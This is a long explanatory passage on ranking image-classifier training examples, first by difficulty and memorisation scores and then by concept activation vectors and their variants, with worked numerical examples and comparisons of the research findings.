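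The fifth score measures how strong differential privacy can be during training while models still label an image correctly. Differential privacy guarantees that the finished model would be nearly the same with or without any single training image. The training program limits how much each image can change the weights at each step and adds random noise. A smaller value of the parameter ε means a stronger guarantee and more noise. Carlini and colleagues trained models at a range of ε values and scored each image by the smallest ε at which a model labelled it correctly. To rule out lucky guesses, they also required 90% of the less private models to label it correctly. With models at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8, a plain handwritten digit 1 might be labelled correctly by all four and score 1, while an unusual one might be labelled correctly only at ε = 8 and score 8.

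This is the only one of the five scores that uses the image's label. The other four measure how firm the models' predictions are, whether or not they match the label. A new photograph of a 9 mislabeled "3" can therefore score as typical on confidence and agreement if all the models predict 9 with high confidence.

Carlini and colleagues also tried and rejected two other scores. One was the size of the loss gradient, which measures how much a training step on an image would change a trained model's weights, but this varied considerably from one trained model to another. The other was the order in which a network learned the images during training, but this changed with the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers).

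The five scores they kept were strongly correlated. Agreement and confidence were the closest pair, as expected, since both summarise the same models' outputs. Boundary distance and holdout retraining also matched closely on the three smaller datasets, probably because both depend on the image's distance to the boundary, although the first moves the image towards the boundary and the second moves the boundary itself.

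Kwok and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger collection of scores that included two of these five. A single underlying dimension, which they interpret as a common notion of difficulty, accounted for about 85% of the variation between images. But scores taken from the same training run may agree partly because they share that run's random variation. In Li and Ni's experiment, the errors of two such scores had a correlation of 0.28. Agreement is therefore better evidence when the scores come from separate runs.

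### Sorting images by where the scores disagree

An image near the bottom of a ranking could be mislabelled, ambiguous, or a good example of a rare kind. Carlini and colleagues tried to separate such cases by looking for images that rank high on some scores and low on others. They merged boundary distance and holdout retraining into one "boundary" score, merged agreement and confidence into an "ensemble" score, and kept the privacy score separate. They then used these cut-offs:

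| Kind of image | Boundary score | Ensemble score | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised exception | Bottom 50% | Top 25% | Bottom 50% |
| Uncommon subgroup | Top 50% | Top 50% | Bottom 25% |
| Typical by every score | Top (no cut-off given) | Top (no cut-off given) | Top (no cut-off given) |

Memorised exceptions are images that models label confidently even though little else in the data supports the label. In the "shirt" class of Fashion-MNIST, they included the picture that looks like a dress, some that look like shorts, and many that look like T-shirts or pullovers, which have classes of their own. The "sneaker" class contained a large cluster of boot-like shoes that were hard to tell from the memorised exceptions in the "ankle boot" class. A network can only separate two such groups by learning the individual pictures. Learning them this way produces high confidence but leaves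 the pictures close to the decision boundary, and private training prevents this kind of learning.

Uncommon subgroups consist of images that are unusual but consistent with one another. The clearest example is the handwritten 1 with serifs, the small strokes at the top and bottom. Carlini and colleagues report finding every serif 1 in the MNIST training set with their cut-offs. The set contains enough of them for an ordinary network to learn the shape, so the network classifies them confidently and they are not especially close to the boundary. Private training limits each image's influence and adds enough noise to obscure what a small group has in common.

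The paper uses the term "canonical prototypes" for images that rank high on all five scores. For the CIFAR-10 class "airplane", this set is meant to exclude misleading images, because one would be included only if all five scores wrongly ranked it high.

These categories come from ranks, so they need checking by eye. If the three merged scores were unrelated, ¼ × ½ × ½, or about 6%, of all images would qualify as memorised exceptions by chance. The real scores are correlated, which should make this rarer, but noise in any of them can still move an image across a cut-off. Carlini and colleagues also grouped the selected images by visual similarity, using a method that leaves stray images ungrouped. This helps because random errors would be unlikely to bring all the serif 1s together. If a group has no obvious shared feature, one could train a new set of models and check whether the same images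 are selected again.

Label errors can also end up in the wrong category. For example, the new image of a 9 labeled "3" can get high boundary and ensemble scores if the models are sure it is a 9, but it gets a low privacy score because no model predicts "3". It then meets the definition of an uncommon subgroup, as do images like the serif 1s.

### Which images people picked

Carlini and colleagues ran an online study to test whether the scores match human judgment. The 400 participants assessed over 100,000 images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each screen showed the name of a class and nine random images from it. Some participants always picked the best image, and others always picked the worst. The researchers added questions with known answers and removed the few people who got them wrong.

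People's choices were correlated with all five scores. For MNIST, 25% of the images they picked as worst were in the bottom tenth by boundary distance, compared with the 10% expected from random picking. Always picking the lowest-scoring of the nine images would give 61% (1 − 0.9⁹). The score therefore captures part of what people noticed, but far from all of it.

In a side study, 50 people saw the same sets of nine images. They agreed on the worst image 80% of the time but on the best only 27% of the time, compared with 11% for random choice. Agreement on the best may be lower partly because a class has many equally good members, so picking the best of several clear photographs of an airplane is close to arbitrary.

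The instructions may also have contributed to the gap. When choosing the worst airplane, participants had to pick any picture that did not show an airplane, and otherwise the one in which it was hardest to tell what was shown. These criteria concern errors and legibility, so a sharp photograph of a very strange aircraft would not be the worst, even though it is atypical. The 80% is therefore better evidence that people can spot bad images than that they agree on what is atypical.

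### The memorisation score

A more direct way to find out whether an image fits the rest of its class is to train models with and without it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define an image's memorisation score as the difference this makes to the model's answer for that image:

mem(x) = P(correct when x is in the training set) − P(correct when x is left out)

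The probabilities are over the randomness of training. A score near 0 usually means that models trained only on the other images classify x correctly, and a score near 1 means that models classify x correctly only if they were trained on it.

Measuring the score of one image to within about 0.1 takes on the order of 100 training runs, so applying the definition literally to 50,000 images would take about 5 million, which is impractical. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the images. Each image is then in the training set of about 70% of the models and missing from the rest, so the same models can be used to score every image. They trained 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100.

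Suppose 1,400 of 2,000 models were trained on the photograph of the pillow from below, and 97% of them label it correctly, compared with 20% of the 600 trained without it. The memorisation score is 0.97 − 0.20 = 0.77, with a standard error of about 0.02. If only five models had been trained without the photograph, the standard error would be about 0.18.

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorisation scores of 0.3 or higher, so memorisation extends well beyond a few unusual images. *Anatomy of a failure*, a 2026 paper on scientific images, reduces computation by estimating memorisation only for the hardest 5% of the training images and treating the rest as roughly equally unmemorised. On a dataset like ImageNet, that shortcut would miss most of the memorised images.

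Feldman and Zhang tested another shortcut on CIFAR-100. They trained one network on all the images, kept its activations, and retrained only the last layer on each random subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found just 38 images with a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers were trained on every image and already placed even atypical ones near others of their class, which leaving an image out of the last layer's retraining does not undo.

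Images with high memorisation scores may be atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. To find those that represent a rare kind, Feldman and Zhang also measured influence, which is how much including a training image raises the chance of a correct answer on a particular test image. They looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. In ImageNet they found 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 were paired with only one training image. In most pairs the two images looked alike, and pairs with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series.

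A memorised image that helps with a similar test image probably belongs to a small, genuine subgroup. But an image can be correctly labelled and still help with no test image. The pillow seen from below, for example, might not help because the test set contains no other pillow from that angle.

### The consistency score

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, ask how much training data a model needs before it can label an image it has not seen. For each image x with label y, they define

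Cₙ(x, y) = P(a model trained on n random images, not including x, labels x as y)

An image's consistency profile shows how often models trained without it classify it correctly, as a function of the training-set size n. Averaging over n gives the consistency score, or C-score. The CIFAR-10 scores come from 18,000 models, 2,000 at each of nine sizes from 10% to 90% of the training set. Doing the same for ImageNet would have taken too much compute, so its scores come from 2,000 models trained on 70% of the images.

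Averaging over training-set sizes separates images that would tie at a single size. For example, 99% of models trained on most of the data might classify each of two pillow photographs correctly. If 95% of models trained on a tenth of the data classify the first photograph correctly, but only 40% classify the second correctly, the first resembles far more of the class.

For any one training-set size, the consistency score is the second term of the memorisation score. Models usually fit their training images almost perfectly, so the first term is close to one and memorisation is close to one minus consistency. For the pillow from below, that gives 1 − 0.20 = 0.80, close to the 0.77 from the full calculation.

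The profile can also help separate kinds of atypical image. An image from a rare subgroup should become easier as the training set grows and other members of the subgroup appear in it. Jiang and colleagues found that some of the lowest-ranked images did not become easier. Accuracy on ambiguous images could even fall, sometimes below chance, because more data strengthened a general pattern that pointed to the wrong class. They compare this to children who learn the "-ed" rule and start saying "goed". They also inspected the lowest-ranked CIFAR images and found probable label errors, ambiguous pictures, and objects in unusual forms, such as a forest on fire and a bottle lying on its side.

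Scores that take much less computation can come close to this ranking. Jiang and colleagues averaged the probability of the correct class over a single training run, which gives high scores to images that the network learns early. On CIFAR-10, this average had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the consistency score. When they gave a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images random labels, over 95% of the lowest-ranked quarter had corrupted labels. By contrast, density measured on raw pixels hardly matched the consistency score, with rank correlations of at most 0.15.

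The success of learning speed can be reconciled with Carlini and colleagues' decision to reject the order of learning. The average probability over a whole run is a smoother measure than the moment at which a network learns an image. Learning speed can also be a good guide to a dataset and still give the wrong rank to a particular photograph, because many images can change places even when the overall correlation is strong.

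### From one architecture to another

Averaging over more runs of one architecture reduces the noise from starting weights and shuffling, but it does not remove the architecture's effect on the ranking. The average converges to that architecture's order, which may differ from another's.

In early studies, different models gave similar results. Jiang and colleagues compared consistency scores from four convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, and found rank correlations above 0.91. Feldman and Zhang found that the sets of memorised images in CIFAR-100 were similar across four architectures, and that the differences mostly followed differences in accuracy. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) reports that prediction depth, the number of layers an image passes through before the network's answer settles, is highly consistent across training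 runs and similar architectures.

However, two rankings with a rank correlation of 0.91 can still place many images far apart. Among 50,000 images, this correlation corresponds to a root mean square shift of about 6,100 places, enough to move a photograph from the bottom tenth into the next tenth or beyond.

Kwok and colleagues found many images whose difficulty depended on the architecture. For most scores, eight such images were enough to tell perfectly whether a network was a VGG or a ResNet, two common convolutional designs. These images looked harder than the eight whose scores changed least. So rankings from different architectures are most likely to conflict at the atypical end, which is also where a researcher would look for label errors and rare subgroups.

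The differences may be larger for transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) started with a convolutional network and a transformer, both pretrained on ImageNet, and trained them further on retinal scans and bird photographs. They scored each image by how quickly the network began misclassifying it after first classifying it correctly. Across ten runs with the same split of the data, the rank correlations between runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.59. On the retinal scans, runs of the same architecture had correlations of 0.45 and 0.59, while the correlation between the two architectures was only 0.30. Their score records only whether answers are right or wrong, so it may be noisier than an average probability, but noise alone does not explain why the correlation between architectures was lower than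 both correlations within them.

A ranking can also be stable across large groups of models. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) ranks ImageNet images by how similarly many networks represent them. Clear images ranked highest and cluttered, ambiguous or atypical ones lowest, and the scores stayed correlated when the pool of networks changed. Pooling architectures reduces the influence of any one design but hides the images on which the designs disagree. A mixed pool is therefore the better choice for studying the images themselves. Someone choosing between a ResNet and a transformer would do better to keep the rankings separate and look at the images whose ranks differ most.

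Comparing rankings from different trained models requires matching the images by identity. Daga and Ramu warn that a new random seed can also change which images are in the training set, so the 500th image in one run may not be the 500th in the next. Comparing scores by position can then make a reproducible ranking look random.

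## Ranking images by a concept the user names

A classifier has no built-in score for a concept such as "striped". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) showed how to make one from example pictures in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Their method turns the examples into a direction in the space of activations, called a concept activation vector (CAV). Images whose activations point in nearly that direction rank high on the concept.

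### From a folder of pictures to a direction

The procedure leaves the classifier as it is and trains only a small extra model, the probe.

1. Collect pictures that show the concept. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures from an image search engine.
2. Collect comparison pictures, usually a random selection.
3. Run both sets through the network and record the activations x at one chosen layer.
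4. Train a linear probe to tell the two sets apart. It computes v·x + b, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and predicts the concept if the result is above zero.
5. Take the weights v as the CAV. They form the normal to the probe's boundary, meaning the direction at right angles to it, and they point to the side with the concept.
6. Sort other images by the cosine of the angle between their activations and the CAV, v·x / (|v| |x|).

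The images in the last step should be new ones, because the probe has already fitted the pictures from the first two.

Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO" trained on ImageNet pictures. The top three pictures all showed pinstripes, which the researchers suggested might relate to the suits or ties that a CEO wears. They also sorted pictures of neckties by a CAV for "model women", and the top three all showed women in neckties.

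They concluded that such rankings help confirm that a CAV reflects its intended concept, and that sorting images with a CAV can reveal biases in the pictures used to train it. If the CEO pictures mostly show people in suits, for example, images of suit fabric will rank high for "CEO".

Three pictures can support only part of this claim. If a fifth of the necktie pictures show women, three random picks would all show women less than 1% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But the CAV might respond to people in general rather than women specifically. If half of the people in the necktie pictures are women, a CAV for "person" would put three women at the top one time in eight. Looking at pictures from across the ranking, including men in neckties, would help show which concept the CAV responds to.

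### Cosine or projection

One can also sort by the projection, v·x / |v|, which is how far the activations extend in the direction of the CAV. The cosine divides this by the length of the activation vector, and the two orders can differ. With a CAV of (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, three images might score as follows:

| Activations | Length | Projection | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 5 | 1 |
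| (10, 0) | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The image at (10, 0) ranks first by projection because its activations are large, although they point well away from the CAV. By cosine, the images at (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) tie for first because their activations both point along the CAV, although those of the second are very weak. Ranking by projection therefore tends to put caricatures first, as sorting by logit does, while ranking by cosine can place faint traces of a concept level with its clearest examples.

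Ranking images by the probe's output gives the same order as ranking them by projection, because b is the same for every image. If b is −2, the probe gives the faint image 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 and predicts that the concept is absent, even though the image is tied for first by cosine. Images whose rank differs a lot between projection and cosine are worth inspecting.

### Concept rankings and TCAV scores

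A ranking by CAV shows how strongly each image expresses the concept in the network's activations. It doesn't show whether the network uses the concept to recognise a class. For that, Kim and colleagues proposed a second measure, the TCAV score (short for "testing with CAVs"). It starts from the sensitivity of the class's logit hₖ to a small step along the CAV:

S(x) = ∇hₖ(x) · v

Here ∇hₖ(x) lists how fast the logit changes as each activation increases. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which S is positive. A score near 1 means moving towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for almost all zebra pictures, and a score near 0 means it lowers the logit for almost all of them.

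In the last layer before the logits, ∇hₖ is the list of weights for class k, so S is the same for every image. If the zebra weights are (2, −1), the CAV (0.6, 0.8) gives S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and the TCAV score is 1. If the sofa weights are (1, −1), S is −0.2 and the score is 0. Neither result affects how the images rank by stripes. In earlier layers S differs between images, but it still doesn't measure their rank. A very striped sofa can rank first for stripes even if the stripes count against the label "sofa".

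Any two sets of pictures will produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training with different random comparison sets, typically 500 times, and kept a result only if the average TCAV score differed significantly from 0.5. This removed a misleading result in which "dotted" scored high for zebras at one layer. The test checks whether the effect on the class is consistent, but not whether the CAV represents what its name suggests.

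### Layers and comparison pictures

The choice of layer affects what the probe can detect. Kim and colleagues found that probes for colours were accurate throughout the network, while probes for objects and people became more accurate in later layers. This is a reason to avoid early layers for complex concepts, but accuracy alone isn't enough to choose a layer.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested whether CAVs for the same concept at two layers are equivalent. If they were, adding the earlier layer's CAV to that layer's activations would change the later layer's activations by exactly the later layer's CAV. For "striped" in ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the change did not match the later layer's CAV, even when they adjusted that CAV to make the match as close as possible. They suggest that the layers represent different components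 of the concept.

The TCAV scores also differed between layers, although the probes for "striped" were more than 96% accurate at every layer Nicolson and colleagues tested. A late layer's scores suggested that stripes made the labels "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, while earlier layers' scores suggested no effect. Leopards have spots, so the late CAV may have represented patterned coats more than stripes. Nicolson and colleagues recommend making CAVs at several layers. For a ranking, this means sorting the same images with each layer's CAV and looking at those whose rank changes most.

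The comparison pictures matter as much as the concept pictures, because the CAV points from one set to the other. Nicolson and colleagues trained probes to detect medical features, such as regular streaks, in photographs of skin lesions. With random lesion photographs as the comparison set, the probes reached only 50% to 65% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. With photographs in which experts had marked the feature as absent, accuracy rose to 60% to 75%. Probes for rulers, dark corners and dark borders reached 80% to 90%.

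Changing the comparison set can also change what the CAV represents. A probe that separates images with regular streaks from images without streaks can succeed by detecting streaks of any kind, so images with irregular streaks might also rank high. To rank images by regularity, one would compare regular streaks with irregular ones.

Kim and colleagues call the result of such a comparison a relative CAV. For textures, they suggest training "striped" against a combined set of dotted and meshed pictures, so that the probe cannot succeed merely by detecting a pattern. However, the score means little for images with neither property. For example, a relative CAV for regular against irregular streaks still ranks lesions without streaks, but their ranks don't measure streak regularity.

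### Taking the difference of two averages

A CAV doesn't have to come from a probe. One can average the activations of each set and subtract:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average for pictures with the concept and μ₋ the average for pictures without it. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, argue that this gives a more faithful concept direction than a probe does. A probe's weights serve to separate the two sets, and that can involve activations that have nothing to do with the concept.

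For example, suppose one activation equals stripes plus brightness and another equals brightness alone. If the striped and plain pictures are equally bright on average, the difference between their average activations points along (1, 0), because only the first activation changes with stripes. A probe does better with the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the brightness and leaves only the stripes. A dim striped picture with stripes 1 and brightness 1 has activations (2, 1), and a bright plain picture with stripes 0 and brightness 3 has activations (3, 3). Projecting them onto (1, 0) gives scores of 2 and 3, which ranks the plain picture higher, while projecting them onto (1, −1) gives 1 and 0, which ranks the striped picture higher.

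The better method therefore depends on the purpose. A TCAV score is meant to show what happens when an image becomes more striped, which in this example means a step along (1, 0). The probe's direction is better for ranking images by how striped they are.

Pahde and colleagues' experiments fit this distinction. The researchers made pairs of images with and without a known concept, such as a timestamp on a skin photograph, extra brightness in a hand X-ray or a particular part on a synthetic bird, so they could compare each CAV with the true direction of change in the activations. At all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction. Probes, however, were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The researchers measured separation with the AUC, which is how often an image with the concept gets a higher projection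 than an image without it. The AUC directly measures how good a ranking is, so the paper's case for averages is weaker for sorting than for other uses of CAVs.

Averages, however, have no settings to tune, whereas probe weights can vary with the random seed and the regularisation (a penalty on large weights), particularly when examples are few. Probes are also sensitive to scale. If one multiplies an activation by 1,000, a probe can make the same predictions with a weight 1,000 times smaller, but the CAV then points in a different direction. Rescaling the activations before training brought the probes' CAVs closer to the true direction, though the averages were still closer.

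### Concepts in more than one cluster

Both methods assume that a concept corresponds to a single direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that a network can separate its classes perfectly without arranging concepts this way. Their example has two striped classes, tigers and zebras, and two classes without stripes, lions and cows.

Suppose the tigers cluster around (1, 1), the zebras around (−1, −1), the lions around (1, −1) and the cows around (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, so the classifier can easily tell the animals apart. But the striped animals, tigers and zebras, are in opposite corners, so no straight line can separate them from the lions and cows. Subtracting the average of the unstriped animals from the average of the striped ones gives no direction to rank along, because both averages are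 (0, 0).

Crabbé and van der Schaar instead look for a concept region, a part of activation space where examples of the concept predominate. The region can have curved edges and consist of several pieces. They define a concept density for an image with activations x:

ρ(x) = (1/N) Σ k(x, pᵢ) − (1/N) Σ k(x, qᵢ)

The pᵢ are the activations of N pictures with the concept, the qᵢ are those of N pictures without it, and k is a kernel like the one in MMD-critic. The density has the same form as MMD-critic's witness function. With one picture per animal and k(x, z) = exp(−|x − z|²), the density is 0.48 at the tiger and zebra corners, −0.48 at the lion and cow corners, and 0 in the middle.

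Sorting images by this density favours those close to the examples. A boldly striped deckchair at (4, 4) would score almost 0 because it is far from all four animals, but it would have a high projection onto a CAV pointing from lions to tigers. In this respect, density resembles the exemplar model of categories, and projection resembles the decision-bound model.

Crabbé and van der Schaar find the region by training a support vector classifier, a kind of probe that can draw curved boundaries. They tested it on handwritten digits, heartbeats and photographs of birds, using 200 examples with the concept and 200 without. It was substantially more accurate than a linear probe, especially in the networks' last layers.

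They also compared TCAV scores with a region score, the share of a class's images that fall inside the concept region. They checked how well each score correlated with the share of the class's images that have the concept, according to human labels. The correlations for the region score were 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. But the comparison favours the region score, which is designed to estimate how common a concept is in a class. TCAV measures whether the concept affects the class's logit, and a concept can be common in a class without affecting it. The results are good evidence that curved regions detect concepts well, but weak evidence that TCAV scores are wrong.

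### When the order follows something else

A ranking meant to order images by "red" might order them by "triangle" instead. Nicolson and colleagues demonstrated this problem using Elements, a dataset of computer-drawn shapes whose colours, textures and positions they could control. In the first version, colour and shape were unrelated, and the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. In the second, triangles were the only red shapes, and the two CAVs were slightly similar. In the third, red and triangles always occurred together, and the two CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for one concept.

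In the second version, "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour is not part of that class's definition. The network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it relied on red. The link between the CAVs probably raised the score. Such a link can come from the network, if red appeared mostly on triangles in its training images, or from the images used to train the probe. Sorting blue triangles and red circles would at least show whether a "red" ranking follows colour or shape.

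CAVs can also depend on position. When the example pictures had stripes only on one side, the CAV gave weight mainly to activations from that side. Sorting by this CAV would rank pictures with stripes on that side above equally striped pictures with stripes elsewhere. Plotting the size of the CAV's weights at each position in the grid of activations can reveal this dependence.

### Probes trained without the concept

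With real photographs, nobody controls what appears alongside a concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well a probe can do without seeing the concept at all. They used a late layer of ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, including cars, dogs and buildings. For horses, the procedure was:

1. Train a standard probe on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without.
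2. Run it on more pictures without horses until it has wrongly labelled 50 of them as horses.
3. Train a second probe to tell these 50 false positives from the original 50 pictures without horses.
4. Test both probes on the same new pictures, 100 with horses and 100 without.

The second probe's training images contain no horses. Even so, probes of this kind averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the real concept, compared with 81% for standard probes. The two CAVs for each concept had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. By comparison, the standard CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

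Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that accuracy is an unreliable sign that a CAV represents its concept, and that standard probes rely heavily on features that only accompany the concept. The first conclusion is secure, because a probe with 74% accuracy might have learned from pictures of horses or from pictures without any, and the accuracy doesn't show which.

The second conclusion is harder to draw from this experiment alone. The false positives are pictures that the first probe scored highly, so they may contain things that resemble the concept as well as things that accompany it. For example, the false positives for "dog" seemed to share features of living animals. A probe trained on other furry animals would detect many dogs without relying on the background.

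The similarity of 0.62 is also partly due to both probes using the same 50 comparison pictures. If p, q and n are three unrelated averages with equal random variation, the vectors p − n and q − n have an expected cosine of about 0.5 because they share n. Probes are not differences of averages, but sharing comparison pictures should make their CAVs more similar in much the same way.

The researchers also tried removing the misleading part of a CAV by subtracting its component along the second probe's CAV, giving v₁ − (v₁·v₂)v₂ when both have length 1. They then generated synthetic images to match the "car" CAV before and after the subtraction. Vegetation and road were much less prominent in the later images. However, the subtraction could also remove something useful if the false positives resembled cars.

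### Two rankings of cars

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They ranked 100 test pictures containing cars by cosine similarity to each of two "car" CAVs. One CAV came from a standard probe, and the other from a segmentation probe trained with outlines of the cars to predict which parts of each picture a car covers.

The standard CAV put street scenes at the top, with roads, plants and buildings around the cars. The segmentation CAV put shiny car parts at the top, and the cars filled more of the picture. Every picture contains a car, so someone who saw only one of the rankings could easily accept it as a ranking by "car". The cars are larger in the segmentation CAV's top pictures because the cosine adds up contributions from every position in the picture, and with a segmentation CAV a large car can add more of them.

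It is unclear which order is right, because typical cars might be the ones in ordinary street scenes or the ones that are easiest to see. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that top-ranked pictures were less effective for detecting misleading features than maps showing which parts of a picture raise the score. The maps showed that a standard probe for "building" responded strongly to the upper corners of pictures, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Top-ranked pictures of buildings would probably not reveal this, since buildings with sky above them look normal.

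### Measuring alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measure for how well a CAV represents its concept, a property they call alignment.

The first is hard accuracy, the probe's accuracy after the background of each test picture is replaced with a random picture that doesn't contain the concept. For example, a horse might appear on a beach, where a probe that relies on grass will fail to detect it.

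The second is the segmentation score, which adds up the positive contributions to the probe's output at each position and gives the share that falls on the object. A probe that responded equally to every part of an image would score the share of the image that the object covers, so small objects lead to low scores.

The third is robustness to changes that should not affect the concept: a mirror image, added noise, removal of colour or a new background. If Δx is the resulting change in the activations and v has length 1, robustness is

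R = 1 − average of |v·Δx| / |Δx|

which equals 1 if the change has no effect on the projection.

They compared several ways of making CAVs. Apart from standard and segmentation probes and differences of averages, they tried a mixed CAV, which is the average of the standard and segmentation CAVs. They also made a position-free version of each, which gives an activation the same weight wherever it occurs in the picture. These are the averages over five repetitions, with 50 training pictures on each side:

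| Method | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 |
| Difference of averages | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 |
| Segmentation probe | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 |
| Standard, position-free | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 |
| Difference of averages, position-free | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 |
| Segmentation, position-free | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 |
| Mixed, position-free | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 |

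No method did well on hard accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The position-free segmentation probe did best, at 60.7%, and was also the most robust to all four changes. The position-free mixed CAV seems the best compromise, since it matches the highest normal accuracy and comes third on hard accuracy, about two points behind the best. Ignoring position improved both kinds of accuracy for every method in the table. It also helped the segmentation probes by lowering the average similarity between their CAVs for different concepts from 0.336 to 0.055. The similarity may have been higher with position included because objects of many kinds tend to appear in the same parts of a picture.

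The drop from 82.9% to 55.1% is the strongest evidence that standard probes depend on backgrounds, but it may exaggerate the effect on a ranking. Pictures with pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which could also disturb the activations of the object. Accuracy also depends on the probe's cut-off. If every new background lowered the scores by the same amount, many horse pictures would fall below the cut-off while their order stayed the same. The AUC on the edited pictures would be a better measure for sorting because it uses only the order.

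Robustness scores also need a baseline, because a CAV that represents nothing could score high. In a layer with 100,000 activations, roughly the size of the one in this study, a random direction would score about 0.997 because it is nearly at right angles to any change. The standard probe scored 0.938 for new backgrounds, and the position-free segmentation probe scored 0.993. The difference between these two scores is still informative.

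The poor results for averages are compatible with those of Pahde and colleagues, because the two studies deal with different kinds of unrelated feature. Subtracting averages cancels a feature that is equally common in both sets, such as brightness in the earlier example, but keeps one that accompanies the concept, such as the road under a car. If a road appears in 99 of 100 car pictures, a single car on a lawn hardly changes the average, but a probe can adjust its boundary to fit that picture. The standard probes did become more accurate with more training pictures, while the averages did not.

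Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend averages when examples are scarce, standard probes when they are plentiful, and segmentation probes when outlines of the object are available. They also suggest adding difficult comparison pictures, such as empty roads and streets when the concept is cars, so that the probe cannot rely on the road alone.

### Different pictures, different vectors

Even an aligned method can give a different CAV each time, because the comparison pictures are a random sample. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random comparison pictures. Going from 30 pictures to 300 cuts the variance to about a tenth and the typical error to about a third. Their experiments with images, text and tables agreed with this result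 for probes, differences of averages and curved regions.

The variance of TCAV scores, by contrast, often stops falling as N grows, because each image counts only as positive or negative. If an image's sensitivity is close to zero, a tiny change in the CAV can change its sign. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging TCAV scores over several runs with a moderate number of comparison pictures in each. For a stable direction, they recommend taking the difference of averages in a single run with as many comparison pictures as possible. They report that taking the difference of averages is about 46 times faster than training a probe.

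The second recommendation applies here because a ranking depends on the CAV's direction. Images with nearly equal scores will still change places from run to run. One can measure how much they move by computing the CAV ten times with different comparison pictures and recording the range of ranks for each image.

Using more comparison pictures makes a CAV more repeatable, but it can't correct what the CAV represents. If all the car pictures show roads, the CAV will also represent roads. Wenkmann and Garreau's theory also treats the concept pictures as fixed, so the choice of those pictures is a separate source of variation. One could roughly estimate this variation by splitting the concept pictures into two halves, making a CAV from each and comparing the two rankings.

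CAVs for the same concept can differ greatly when the pictures come from different collections. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, made CAVs for 32 concepts in a network that recognises scenes, once with pictures from the ADE20k dataset and once with pictures from the Pascal dataset. The probes worked well on new pictures from their own dataset, with average AUCs of 92.0% and 88.1%. But the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.087. The highest was 0.267, for "ceiling", and the lowest was −0.024, for "rock".

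The datasets differ in ways that could explain this. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on the bed, while ADE20k's don't. A probe for any piece of furniture could therefore learn to associate it with different things, depending on the dataset.

Two CAVs with low similarity can still rank images similarly. For example, the CAVs (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) have a similarity of 0, but if all the images have the same second activation, both CAVs sort them by the first. The activations of real images often vary much more in some directions than in others, so something similar could happen with CAVs from ADE20k and Pascal. Sorting the same images by each CAV and computing the rank correlation would test this directly.

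Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing concept pictures from a dataset similar to the classifier's training data, and using only concepts that a probe can learn easily. The second recommendation rules out many concepts, because those in common datasets are often harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. In one of their examples, an explanation of the class "bathroom" used the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to detect than the bathroom. A probe for "bathtub" could then score well by detecting bathrooms rather than bathtubs, and a ranking by "bathtub" could place bathrooms without a visible tub near the top.

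## Ranking images by features and groups found in the network

A user makes a concept activation vector from example pictures of a concept, so the method only helps with concepts the user has already thought of. Someone who doesn't suspect that many of ImageNet's carton images contain a watermark won't collect pictures of watermarks. The alternative is to sort the images by individual features that the network already computes, then work out what the top images for each feature have in common.

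### Sorting by a single neuron

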